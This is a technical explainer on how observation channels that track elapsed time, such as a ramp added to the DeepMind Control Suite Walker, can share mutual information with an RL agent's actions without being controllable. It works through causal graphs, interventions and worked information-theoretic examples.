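# Reward-correlated spurious signals in reinforcement learning: how variables that follow task progress appear to depend on actions

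## Observations, actions and the difference between dependence and influence

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a list of measurements, picks an action and collects a numerical reward, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that earned more. The agent's actions may have no effect on some of these measurements. Those measurements can still rise and fall with its actions and reward because all of them change as the task goes on, so an algorithm that relies only on statistics will treat them as useful. The correlation is real and would appear again in new data, but statisticians call it spurious because acting on it achieves nothing.

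### A walking robot with one channel too many

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) released a set of simulated robots for comparing learning algorithms. One of them, the Walker, is a two-legged figure confined to a vertical plane. The agent moves it with six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque per joint, and receives an observation vector of 24 numbers, each called an observation dimension. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) lists these as body orientations (which determine the joint angles), torso height and joint velocities. An episode is a run of 1000 steps.

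Suppose we append a twenty-fifth number to the observation. It follows the curve 1 − exp(−κt), where t is the number of steps since the episode began and κ sets how soon the curve flattens. With κ at 0.005, this channel reads 0.39 at step 100, 0.63 at step 200 and 0.92 at step 500, then barely changes. The readings are the same whether the robot walks, falls over or receives no torque. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) adds channels of this kind to the Walker and five other tasks from the suite. Those channels also include an oscillation at the frequency of a gait and random noise, but the ramp alone is enough to show the problem.

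A Walker that has learned to walk starts each episode in a different pose, gains speed, and then settles into a regular gait. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) reports a similar pattern for trained policies on two other legged robots, which stepped irregularly while they stabilised themselves and then tended towards near-periodic footsteps. The settled walk is a limit cycle, a loop of joint angles and velocities that the motion keeps returning to, and *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) adds that the controller must continuously correct deviations from it. The torques at the start of an episode therefore differ from those later on. The ramp also rises over the episode, so a plot of torque against the ramp will show a relation even though the torques do not affect the ramp.

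Liu and colleagues explain the relation by saying that "policy actions also accumulate over the episode". This wording is loose, because torques do not add up from one step to the next. For the argument to hold, the mix of torques only has to change with elapsed time.

Reward often follows a similar course. For the Cheetah, another robot in the suite, the reward is forward speed in metres per second divided by ten, limited to between 0 and 1, so it rises as the robot accelerates and levels off once the speed is steady. The Walker's walking and running tasks also reward forward speed. Liu and colleagues chose the ramp to resemble this within-episode reward curve and call channels built on it reward-correlated distractors. A distractor is any observation dimension that actions do not affect and that does not affect the task's dynamics or reward.

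The ramp is also a progress signal, meaning an observation dimension whose value follows how far the episode or task has advanced. Not every progress signal is a distractor. The walker task in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) includes the coordinates of the robot's centre of mass among its 21 observation numbers. The distance covered grows over an episode much as the ramp does, but it grows because the robot's legs move it forward. A progress signal computed from the true state, like this one, is a progress readout. The ramp is a clock-driven signal because it depends only on elapsed time and any noise, though it can look like a progress readout on a graph.

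### Policies, returns and values

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. The behaviour policy for a dataset is the rule that chose the actions in it.

The example code in the suite's documentation runs an episode by drawing every torque uniformly between its limits at every step. These torques have the same distribution at step 5 as at step 900, so they are unrelated to the ramp. The distribution of a trained policy's torques does change with elapsed time. People also use "random" for actions that aren't drawn uniformly. Liu and colleagues, for example, gather part of their data with an untrained policy that outputs sine waves plus a weak response to the robot's state, and such torques can also vary with elapsed time.

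Rewards in the suite lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the return, the sum of rewards over an episode of 1000 steps, lies between 0 and 1000. Many learning algorithms also estimate a value function, which gives, for each state, the expected sum of future rewards if the agent keeps to its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward i steps ahead weighted by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. With γ at 0.99, a Walker that earns 0.9 at every step from now on has a value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. A Walker lying on the ground has a lower value because it has to get up first.

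The agent does not have this function and must estimate it from observations, typically with a neural network. For a policy that ignores the ramp, the true value of a Walker's state does not depend on the clock. The cut-off at step 1000 does not change this, because *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the same software, tells users to treat an episode that ends there as if it could have continued indefinitely. But an estimate that takes the ramp as an input can still depend on the clock.

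### Dependence, measured in bits

Mutual information, written I(A;D), is the number of bits that knowing D removes from the uncertainty about A. It is zero only if the two are independent. For a small example, take a log of 1000 Walker steps and sort it crudely, with torque A either strong or light and the ramp channel D either low or high:

| | Channel low | Channel high |
|---|---|---|
| Strong torque | 400 steps | 100 steps |
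| Light torque | 100 steps | 400 steps |

The two torque levels are equally likely overall, so without seeing the channel there is one bit of uncertainty about the torque. Of the 500 steps where the channel is high, 80% have light torque, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. The low column leaves the same amount. Seeing the channel therefore removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty, so I(A;D) = 0.28. It would be zero with 250 steps in every cell, and one bit if the two cells of 100 were empty and the others held 500 each.

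The general formula sums over all pairs of values:

I(A;D) = Σ p(a,d) log₂ [ p(a,d) / (p(a) p(d)) ]

Swapping A and D leaves the measure unchanged, so a large value cannot show which of the two affects the other, or whether either does. Better measures of the same type have the same limitation. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that correlation, dependence and regression can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, but influence and confounding cannot. The 1000 logged steps would look the same if light torque did push the channel up.

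### Influence, and what "do" means

Influence is defined by what would happen under an intervention. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) uses a model with one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some noise. An intervention on X, now usually written do(x), replaces the equation for X with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the Walker, this means disconnecting the policy from the motors and supplying a torque from another source. The new torque may be constant or random, as long as the rule that sets it does not depend on anything that normally determines the action.

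Conditioning on an action and setting it can give opposite answers. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe a clinic with two treatments, where a patient's age is a number U distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to patients with U of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if U is below 0.4 − Δ. When Δ is 0.2, treatment 0 is never worse and sometimes better. Yet its recorded recovery rate is 0%, against 25% for treatment 1, because the only patients who received it were too old to recover on either treatment. More records from the same physicians would not correct this error. If the physicians assigned treatments without regard to age, the recovery rates would be 40% for treatment 0 and 20% for treatment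 1.

Liu and colleagues use the do-operator to say which parts of an observation an agent controls. Observation dimension i is controllable if, for some component j of the action, some value u and some delay h of at least one step,

P(oᵢ at t+h | do(aⱼ at t = u)) ≠ P(oᵢ at t+h).

The left side is the distribution of the reading h steps after someone forces the torque to u, and the right side is its distribution when the behaviour policy acts as usual. Forcing a knee motor to full power at step 200 shifts the knee's velocity at step 201, so the velocity dimension is controllable. The ramp reads 0.634 at step 201 whether or not the motor is forced. In the table, the channel is high in 80% of the steps with light torque, but if someone had overridden the policy and applied light torque at all 1000 steps, the channel would still have been high in 500 of them.

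The word "some" matters in the definition because forcing a value that the policy was about to choose anyway changes nothing, so finding no effect from one value proves little. Delay matters too, because an effect that passes through two other variables before it reaches a sensor may not show up after a single step.

The definition is not always equivalent to the existence of a causal chain from the action to the dimension, although Liu and colleagues treat it that way. For example, if an action can only be +1 or −1, a sensor might multiply it by the result of a hidden fair coin, also +1 or −1. The sensor then reads +1 half the time whichever action is set, so the inequality fails even though the action affects the reading. An assumption called faithfulness rules out exact cancellations like this, and Liu and colleagues adopt it when they turn the definition into a test that randomises the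 actions. The assumption seems safe for torques and joints.

### Confounders and back-door paths

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Walker's graph needs four points: elapsed time, torque, knee velocity and the ramp. One arrow runs from torque to knee velocity. Another runs from elapsed time to torque and summarizes an indirect effect, in which the robot's speed and posture change during the episode and the trained policy reacts to them. A third runs from elapsed time to the ramp, because t appears in the ramp's formula, but no arrow runs from torque to the ramp.

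The torque and the ramp are still connected by a path through elapsed time, which has an arrow to each of them. Pearl calls this a back-door path because it enters the torque through an arrow that points at it. Elapsed time is the confounder, a common cause that makes the two variables dependent although neither affects the other. If the policy also takes the ramp as an input, the graph gains an arrow from the ramp to the torque. This arrow is another back-door path, and the torque still has no effect on the ramp.

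An intervention deletes every arrow into the torque, which closes all the back doors. Any relation that remains must follow arrows that leave the torque. As Pearl states it, an intervention can affect only the descendants of the variable that someone sets. The other way to close a back door is to hold the confounder fixed, which here means comparing the same step across many episodes. That requires knowing what the confounder is, and according to Pearl, statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding. The ramp's confounder is known because someone wrote the ramp's formula. On a real machine with a few hundred unlabelled sensor channels, there may be nobody who knows what the confounder is.

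Confounders other than time have the same effect, and they can make a useless channel look better than a useful one. Liu and colleagues prove this with a hidden variable C that varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1. The action and a distractor are each C plus independent noise, and a true state variable is a multiple of the action plus its own noise. If the multiple is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the action and the distractor and 2 for the state variable, the distractor shares 0.74 bits of information with the action. The state variable shares only 0.20 bits, even though the action affects it and not the distractor.

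Those numbers matter when there are more channels than an agent can handle and the useless ones must be dropped before training. A selector is a procedure that scores observation dimensions and keeps some of them, and its mask is the list of what it keeps and drops. A selector that ranks dimensions by mutual information with the actions would keep the distractor here and drop the state variable. Two questions remain. The first is how the passing of time can produce this dependence with no other hidden variable. The second is how the dependence affects selectors, and agents that learn from reward with a progress signal among their inputs.

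## Which progress signals actions cause and which they do not

A signal can follow progress because it depends on the clock, because it measures what the robot has done, or because an unrecorded variable affects both the signal and the actions. A plot of the signal against the actions can look the same in all three cases, but their causal graphs differ. In *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, Trimponias and Dietterich (2023) call a state variable exogenous if, given its current reading, setting the action at any step to any value leaves the distribution of the variable's later readings unchanged. They prove that this holds exactly when no chain of arrows in the causal graph leads from any action to a later reading of the variable.

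The chain can have any number of links, of any strength. Forcing the action has no visible effect on the coin-flip sensor from the previous section, but Trimponias and Dietterich would not call that sensor exogenous, because the effect would be visible in the same graph if the coin were slightly unfair.

### Signals that follow the clock

In the Walker's graph, elapsed time drives both the ramp and the torques, and setting the torques leaves the ramp unchanged. A step counter and a conveyor belt that runs at a fixed speed have the same graph.

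An oscillation generated by a formula in time t does not depend on the agent's actions, even if it has the frequency of a gait. The Walker's knee angle swings at about the same frequency, so the two curves may be hard to tell apart on a plot. If someone cuts the power to the motors, the knee stops swinging but the formula's oscillation continues.

### Readouts of the true state

Actions affect a progress readout by changing the state it measures. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark built on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, gives reward so that the running total is proportional to the character's horizontal distance from its starting point, which means the total always rises when the character moves right and falls when it moves left. A display of that total would be a progress readout. Holding down the right button for 100 steps would leave the display higher than holding down the left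 one, provided nothing blocked the character's way. Actions affect distance to a target in the same way, but that distance shrinks as the task advances.

A variable can be controllable but useless for choosing actions. The Walker's torques determine how far it has travelled, but its reward depends on speed, and on level ground the best torque is the same at metre 3 as at metre 30. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such variables in a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. It divides the model's internal representation into four groups, according to whether the content is controllable and whether it is relevant to reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the action as an input, and only the two reward-relevant groups feed the reward predictor. Distance travelled would belong in the group that is controllable but irrelevant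 to reward.

These labels describe what each group is meant to hold. All four groups also take the whole current video frame as input, and that frame already shows the results of earlier actions, so the design alone does not keep those results out of an "uncontrollable" group.

Researchers sometimes call a readout spurious for a reason unrelated to whether actions affect it. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that rely on features correlated with progress, such as the timer in Sonic. They point out that the game's background objects move backward as the character moves forward, so the agent's actions cause the scrolling. In one synthetic task, the agent observes 100 useful numbers and 1000 nuisance numbers, all computed from the same state. The formula for the nuisance numbers changes between levels, so a policy that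 relies on them does badly on a new one. But an action that changes the state will generally change the nuisance numbers too, so a selector that keeps every controllable dimension would keep them.

### Signals that share a hidden cause with the actions

Suppose a computer logs the throttle of a delivery vehicle and the exposure time of a camera during an afternoon drive. As the light fades, the driver slows down and the camera lengthens its exposure. The log does not record the light. Daylight affects both the throttle and the exposure time, so the two are correlated, but forcing the throttle open would not shorten the exposure.

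This resembles the graph of the ramp, with daylight in place of elapsed time. But comparing logs from the same time of day would not remove the relation, because the driver is slower and the exposure longer on a cloudy afternoon than at the same hour on a clear one. Removing it would require comparing logs at the same light level, which nobody recorded.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that such hidden causes are a problem when learning from another agent's data. An agent that learns from its own experience can observe everything its policy used, so no unobserved variable can influence both its exploratory actions and the rewards that follow. An agent that learns from another's records may lack something the other agent saw. In one of their examples, a driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the learner's data contain only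 positions and speeds. In such data, braking will often come just before the car in front slows down, although pressing the brake does not affect that car.

A hidden cause can also make an action's real effect look larger than it is. In a football example from Schulte and Poupart, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. The shot scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each of them is healthy half the time. A coach who cannot see the players' health observes that half of the shots go in. If the coach ordered every player close to the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would score, because half of the shooters would be unhealthy.

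Although the Walker learns from its own experience, the ramp can still appear related to its torques, because the argument covers only probabilities conditional on everything the policy observed. Elapsed time affects the torques through posture and velocity, which the policy observes. Among steps with the same posture and velocity, the torques differ only through the policy's random noise, which is unrelated to the ramp. A selector that compares torque with the ramp alone does not hold posture and velocity fixed, so it still detects a relation.

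Schulte and Poupart count an agent as learning online even if it stores its experience and reuses data from its earlier policies. If training takes weeks and the laboratory light changes over that time, the date is related to both the policy version and a light sensor's readings. The date can then act as a hidden common cause, even though all the data are the agent's own, unless the log records which version chose each action.

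### When the policy reads the signal

A policy can read any of the signals above, just as it can read the ramp, and doing so adds an arrow from the signal to the action. This arrow never changes whether actions affect the signal, because it adds no path from the action to the signal. A ramp that the policy reads alters how the robot moves, but it remains a distractor because it appears in neither the physics nor the reward formula.

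When the policy observes a readout of the distance travelled, torque changes the distance, and the distance then changes later torques. Forcing a single torque therefore affects the readout both directly and through the policy's response, so the size of the effect depends on the policy that chooses the later torques.

Because of the extra arrow, comparing the same step across many episodes can also fail. Suppose the ramp carries noise that lasts for several steps, and the policy applies less torque when the channel reads high. At step 200 the noiseless ramp is at 0.63, but in some episodes the channel reads higher. The policy applies less torque in those episodes, and the channel is still high at step 201. Low torque then correlates with a high reading even among observations from the same step, although forcing low torque would not raise the channel. An analyst would have to hold the earlier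 reading fixed as well as the step, or set the actions at random.

### A benchmark description that changed

Liu and colleagues' paper introduces Interventional Boundary Discovery, a procedure that randomises actions to look for controllable dimensions. Two versions of the paper describe its reward-correlated distractors differently, which shows how easily a clock can be confused with a readout.

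The appendix to the first version, which Liu wrote alone, describes drift processes whose rate is correlated with episode progress, such as distance travelled or target proximity. It also states that actions do not causally influence these processes. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. Suppose a channel rises at every step by 0.001 for each metre the robot has covered so far. A Walker that advances 2 centimetres per step has covered 10 metres by step 500, and the channel has risen by about 2.5. If the torques are zero from the start, the robot collapses near its starting point and the channel hardly moves. The torques therefore affect the rate of drift by changing the robot's speed and so the distance it covers.

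"Correlated" could also have a weaker meaning, that the channel resembles distance without depending on it. For example, a programmer could record how distance grows in a typical run and play the same curve back in every episode, whatever the robot does.

The later version, by Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, is consistent with that reading. Its channels are the ramp, oscillation and noise from the previous section, and their dynamics depend only on episode time, not on state, reward or actions. Both versions include 6 such channels in the setting with 50 distractors and 14 in the setting with 100, and report the same returns in a comparison on four tasks, so probably only the description of the benchmark changed.

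This distinction affects how a selector should be scored. Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm must reach a target, has 6 true dimensions. If the 6 reward-correlated channels in the 50-distractor setting had followed the arm's real distance to the target, a perfect test of whether actions influence a dimension would have kept all 12, and the benchmark would have counted the 6 channels as mistakes.

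### A proof that changed

The two versions also give different proofs of the proposition that mutual information can rank a distractor above a controllable dimension. Liu first used a distractor that was a noisy copy of the state. A policy reacts to the state, so the copy shares information with the action that follows. But earlier actions helped produce that state, so they also affect the copy through it. If forcing a torque raises a joint's velocity by 1, a noisy copy of that velocity also rises by 1 on average.

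The copy is therefore controllable under the paper's definition, which allows any delay of at least one step. The first proof shows at most that mutual information can rank a redundant controllable dimension above another controllable one. That ranking is a problem for an agent with limited capacity, but it does not involve mistaking a distractor for something the agent controls.

The later proof replaces the copied state with the hidden common cause C from the previous section. Written out for the action A, the distractor D and the true state variable S, its linear-Gaussian construction is

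A = C + noise

D = C + noise

S = βA + noise

where β is not zero, and C and the three noise terms are independent normal variables with mean zero. Write v_C for the variance of C, and v_A, v_D and v_S for the variances of the noise in A, D and S. Arrows run from C to A, from C to D and from A to S. No path leads from A to D, so this time D really is a variable that the action does not affect.

The mutual information between two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which gives

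I(A;D) = −½ log₂ [ 1 − v_C² / ((v_C + v_A)(v_C + v_D)) ]

I(A;S) = ½ log₂ [ 1 + β²(v_C + v_A) / v_S ]

The noise in the state variable, v_S, appears only in the second formula. Increasing it pushes I(A;S) towards zero without changing I(A;D). So whenever C varies at all, a large enough v_S makes I(A;D) greater than I(A;S), and the proposition holds.

In the earlier example, the noise in S had a standard deviation of 2, and the distractor ranked above the state variable. With the other values unchanged, the ranking reverses when that standard deviation falls to about 0.84. At 0.5, the state variable scores 1.29 bits and the distractor 0.74. The proposition shows that the wrong ranking can occur, but how often it occurs with real sensors has to be measured.

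Setting the action without regard to C distinguishes the state variable from the distractor at any noise level. In the example's logged data, the distractor averages 1.6 when the action is 2, because actions tend to be high when C is high. If someone sets the action to 2 regardless of C, the distractor averages 0, as it does for any forced value. The state variable averages 2 in both cases.

Adding randomness to the policy gives part of the same benefit. Raising the standard deviation of the action's own noise from 0.5 to 3, while the noise in S stays at 2, makes most of the variation in the action come from a source unrelated to C. The distractor then shares only 0.06 bits of information with the action, while the state variable shares 0.90.

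The calculation assumes that each action and its paired distractor reading depend on the same draw of C. It also gives C a constant mean and variance, so nothing in the construction increases over an episode as elapsed time does. The result therefore does not yet show that elapsed time can serve as C.

### Sorting everyday signals

Whether actions cause a signal can depend on small details of the sensor or game. A robot's battery loses charge while the robot stands idle and loses more when its motors run, so the battery level depends on both elapsed time and actions. A timer's reading at step 500 does not depend on how well the agent plays, but if reaching the goal ends the episode, good play changes the timer's final reading.

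An exogenous signal, which the agent cannot affect, is not a distractor if the agent needs it to choose good actions. Trimponias and Dietterich give the example of a mobile phone network, where the settings of the base stations do not change how many customers there are or where they go. A good policy still depends on the customers, and a typical reward is minus the number of customers with low bandwidth. Similarly, a solar-powered robot may need to track daylight, and an agent with a deadline may need a timer.

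| Signal | What moves it | Would setting the actions change it? | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Elapsed time | No | Checkpoints that add extra time |
| Battery level | Idle drain and motor load | Yes | Motors that run on a separate supply |
| Scrolling background | The character's position | Yes | A backdrop that scrolls at a fixed speed |
| Daylight | Sun and weather | No | A light sensor on a robot that can move into shade |
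| Score display | Game events that actions bring about | Yes | Points that accrue at a fixed rate |

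## How elapsed time creates mutual information with actions

A log of many episodes records an action A and a signal reading D at every step. A selector usually pools these action-signal pairs, ignoring the step each came from. Picking a pair from the pool at random also picks its step T at random, so T has a probability distribution even though time itself is not random. If all episodes have the same length, every step is equally likely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, treat time the same way when searching for causal links in drifting data.

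### Independent at each step, dependent in the pool

Suppose D is clock-driven and the policy does not read it. Take only the pairs from step 200. D is then a fixed number g(200) plus noise. The action differs between episodes because the starting pose and the policy's own randomness differ, but neither has any connection with the noise in D. At step 200, A and D are therefore independent, and the same holds at every other step:

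p(a,d | t) = p(a | t) p(d | t)

The conditional mutual information I(A;D|T) is 0. It is the number of bits that A and D share among pairs from the same step, averaged over the steps.

In the pool, the probability of seeing a together with d is the average of that product over all steps. If A and D were independent in the pool, it would equal the average of p(a | t) times the average of p(d | t). The gap between an average of products and a product of averages is a covariance:

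p(a,d) − p(a) p(d) = Cov_T [ p(a | T), p(d | T) ]

The action A and the reading D are dependent in the pool exactly when, for some pair of values, their probabilities rise and fall together over the episode or move in opposite directions. On the Walker, light torque and high ramp readings both become more likely late in the episode.

### A limit on the shared information

Because A and D are connected only through time, they cannot share more information with each other than either shares with time:

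I(A;D) ≤ min { I(A;T), I(D;T) }

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that no processing of a variable can add information about where it came from. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof that splits one quantity in two ways. Here the quantity is the information that A shares with D and T together:

I(A;D,T) = I(A;T) + I(A;D|T)

I(A;D,T) = I(A;D) + I(A;T|D)

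Since I(A;D|T) is zero, I(A;D) = I(A;T) − I(A;T|D). Mutual information is never negative, so I(A;D) ≤ I(A;T). Exchanging A and D in the argument gives I(A;D) ≤ I(D;T).

The subtracted term, I(A;T|D), is the information the action still provides about the step once D is known. A noiseless ramp has a different value at every step, so D identifies the step exactly, the term is zero, and I(A;D) equals I(A;T).

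If the distribution of actions is the same at every step, I(A;T) is zero and the signal shares no information with the actions, however steeply it rises. It also shares none if its own distribution never changes. Both distributions must vary with time for A and D to be dependent, but that alone does not guarantee dependence. For example, strong torque might be more common in quarters 1 and 2 of an episode, and high readings more common in quarters 1 and 3. Both probabilities vary with time, but their covariance across quarters is zero, and A and D are independent when the quarters are pooled.

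Two variables that change over training can appear linked even if they change at different rates. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) paired learning agents from separate runs, all of which explored less as training went on. A standard significance test indicated a link between every pair, even when the agents' exploration started at different levels or declined at different rates.

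### A two-phase example

An episode has two equally long phases. The action is +1 with probability 0.9 in phase 1 and 0.1 in phase 2, and −1 otherwise. The signal D is +1 with probability 0.9 in phase 1 and 0.1 in phase 2, and −1 otherwise, whatever the agent does. A controllable variable S equals the action 70% of the time and its opposite the other 30%.

In phase 1, A and D are both +1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both −1 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. Phase 2 gives the same figure. Write h(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, of a variable that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p:

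h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Over the whole episode each action is equally likely, which gives

I(A;D) = 1 − h(0.82) = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320

I(A;S) = 1 − h(0.7) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119

A selector with room for one variable would keep D, which the agent cannot affect, and drop S, which it can.

| How the analyst compares them | Bits shared with D | Bits shared with S |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with the policy's own actions | 0.32 | 0.12 |
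| Pooled, with +1 and −1 equally likely at every step | 0 | 0.12 |
| Within each phase, with the policy's own actions | 0 | 0.04 |

The limit from the previous section is 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 bits here, for both I(A;T) and I(D;T). *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) describes tighter limits that account for the noise. If a two-valued signal is wrong with probability δ, at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information gets through. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 64% of 0.53, or 0.34 bits, close to the actual 0.32.

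D could be less accurate than this and still outrank S. If D identifies the phase correctly with probability q, it agrees with the action with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. S agrees with the action 70% of the time, so D scores higher whenever q is above 0.75.

Uniformly random actions remove the problem because they are unrelated to the phase. Comparing within a phase also brings D to zero, but it weakens the evidence for S. In phase 1 the action is nearly always +1, so S has little variation to follow. S is +1 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the shared information is h(0.66) − h(0.7) = 0.925 − 0.881 = 0.044 bits.

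The missing 0.075 bits are information that S shares with the phase. S has this information only because the action affects S, so it is real evidence of control, but comparing within phases removes it along with the spurious part. The number of steps needed to detect a dependence is roughly inversely proportional to the shared information, so confirming that S is related to the action now takes about 2.7 times as many steps.

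### The ramp with noise

For a continuous version, let the signal be a curve plus noise, and let the mean action be proportional to the same curve:

D = g(T) + noise

A = b g(T) + noise

Write V for the variance of g(T) over the steps of the episode, and v_A and v_D for the variances of the two independent noise terms. The correlation r between A and D satisfies

r² = [ b²V / (b²V + v_A) ] × [ V / (V + v_D) ]

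Each factor is the share of one variable's variance that elapsed time accounts for. r² does not depend on the sign of b, so torques that fall over the episode produce as much dependence as torques that rise.

The earlier formula for jointly normal variables, −½ log₂(1 − r²), then gives the approximate number of bits they share. For the ramp 1 − exp(−κt) over an episode of L steps, with x = κL,

V = (1 − e^(−2x)) / 2x − [ (1 − e^(−x)) / x ]²

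With κ at 0.005 and 1000 steps, V is 0.0605. Suppose the mean torque is 0.5 g(t), and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.2 for the torque and 0.1 for the ramp. Time then accounts for 27% of the variance in the torque and 86% in the signal. The product of these fractions is r², so r = 0.49, which corresponds to about 0.19 bits. The table varies the ramp's noise and the episode length, with everything else held fixed.

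| Steps in the episode | Standard deviation of the ramp's noise | Correlation | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 1000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 1000 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Noise in the signal obscures elapsed time, which weakens the signal's statistical dependence on actions. Smoothing, a routine treatment for noisy sensors, strengthens that dependence again. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging the signal over 25 steps cuts the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the mutual information from 0.04 to about 0.19 bits.

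Episode length affects the score because it determines how much of the curve the data cover. The ramp has little time to rise in 100 steps, while in 10,000 steps both the ramp and the mean torque are flat for most of the episode. V is largest at about 650 steps. An analyst who records short trial runs can therefore get a different score from one who records full episodes, even with the same policy and signal.

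These figures are approximations, because a ramp that spends much of its time near its ceiling is not normally distributed. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) shows that the mutual information is at least −½ log(1 − r²) when each variable is normal on its own, but not in general. The paper gives an example with a correlation close to 1 and mutual information close to 0.

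In the less extreme two-phase example, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the formula for normal variables gives 0.38 bits instead of the true 0.32. *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) gives the exact formula 1 − h((1 + r)/2) for variables that take two values equally often, and it returns 0.32 here.

Foster and Grassberger suggest replacing the values of each variable by their ranks. The guaranteed minimum is then close to the value from the normal formula. At a rank correlation of 0.52, the minimum is 0.219 bits and the formula gives 0.226. In the 1000-step ramp example, I(A;T) also cannot exceed 0.23 bits if the torque noise is normal, because a normal variable has the largest entropy for a given variance. The same limit applies to I(A;D), whatever the shape of the ramp or its noise.

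### Why an agent's actions change over time

The Walker's torques change as it starts moving and settles into a steady gait. In another common pattern, a robot arm reaching for a target needs large torques to approach it and small ones to hold its position. If targets lie on both sides equally often, the mean torque may be zero throughout while the spread of torques shrinks. The correlation with a ramp is then zero, so the normal formula gives zero mutual information. The actual mutual information is positive, because a small torque is more likely when the ramp is high.

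Exploration can also vary with time. *When should agents explore?* (2021) tests agents that switch between exploring and exploiting within an episode. In each of seven Atari games, at least one form of switching gave clear gains. If every episode begins in the same mode, early and late actions differ in how random they are.

More often, exploration declines over all of training. The relevant time is then the age of the policy, and any signal that drifts over the same hours or weeks can share information with the actions. In one of the games that Papadopoulos and Psannis used, each agent chose all its actions at random at first, but only 2% of them from round 7,823 of 12,000. They measured transfer entropy, which is the information that one agent's current action adds about another's next action once the other's current action is known. Between agents that had never met, the median was 0.0119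 bits over the full run but 0.00014 bits over the last 4,000 rounds, when exploration was constant. The weakest 5% of real links between agents in the same game were below about 0.0075 bits, which is less than the full-run median for agents that had never met.

A constant exploration rate reduces the problem but does not remove it, because learning also changes the policy. Papadopoulos and Psannis still found more apparent links than chance would produce when they kept exploration constant from the start, and even more when they replaced tables of values with neural networks.

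A policy that only oscillates may show much less of the effect. Suppose the torque is a sine wave with a period of 50 steps. It completes 20 cycles in 1000 steps and has the same average in each, so it has little overall trend in common with the ramp. Its correlation with the noiseless ramp is about −0.05, and the normal formula gives 0.0015 bits. If the wave starts at a random point of its cycle in each episode, every step has the same distribution of torques, and I(A;D) is exactly zero.

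If the wave always starts at the same point, the step number determines the torque, so a precise enough clock signal would reveal it. Noise usually prevents this. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the step number inferred from the ramp is uncertain by about 20 steps at the start of the episode and by more than 240 steps, or nearly five cycles, at step 500. But a clock-driven oscillation with the same period as the torque can stay aligned with it throughout, so the two may share a great deal of information.

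The argument that torques drift over an episode may apply only weakly to the sine-wave policy that Liu and colleagues use to gather part of their data. Under that policy, any dependence between actions and the reward-correlated channels may therefore come from the channels' oscillation rather than their ramp.

Comparing actions at matched times can miss real control when the controller is open-loop. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), oscillators generate a desired position for each joint of a simulated walking robot, and a simple feedback controller converts these positions into torques. If the oscillators start at the same point in every episode, the desired positions at any given step are always the same. If those positions are treated as the action, the action does not vary among pairs from the same step, so I(A;S|T) is zero for every variable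 S, including the joint angles that the robot controls.

### When the policy reads the signal

The limit on I(A;D) assumes that the policy ignores D. Suppose instead that the policy in the two-phase example bases its action on D, choosing +1 with probability 0.9 when D is +1 and 0.1 when D is −1. A and D then agree 90% of the time and share 0.53 bits. The action matches the phase only 82% of the time, so I(A;T) is 0.32 bits and I(A;D) exceeds the limit.

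Comparing within phases no longer removes the dependence, which runs from the signal to the action. In phase 1, D is wrong 10% of the time, and the action tends to follow the error. Within a phase, the mutual information between D and the action is h(0.82) − h(0.9) = 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.21 bits, against 0.07 bits for the controllable variable S, so D is still wrongly ranked above S.

If I(A;D) is clearly larger than the limit, I(A;T), elapsed time alone cannot explain the relation between the actions and the signal. Either the policy reads the signal, the actions affect it, or the actions and the signal share another cause. A value below the limit does not rule out any of these.

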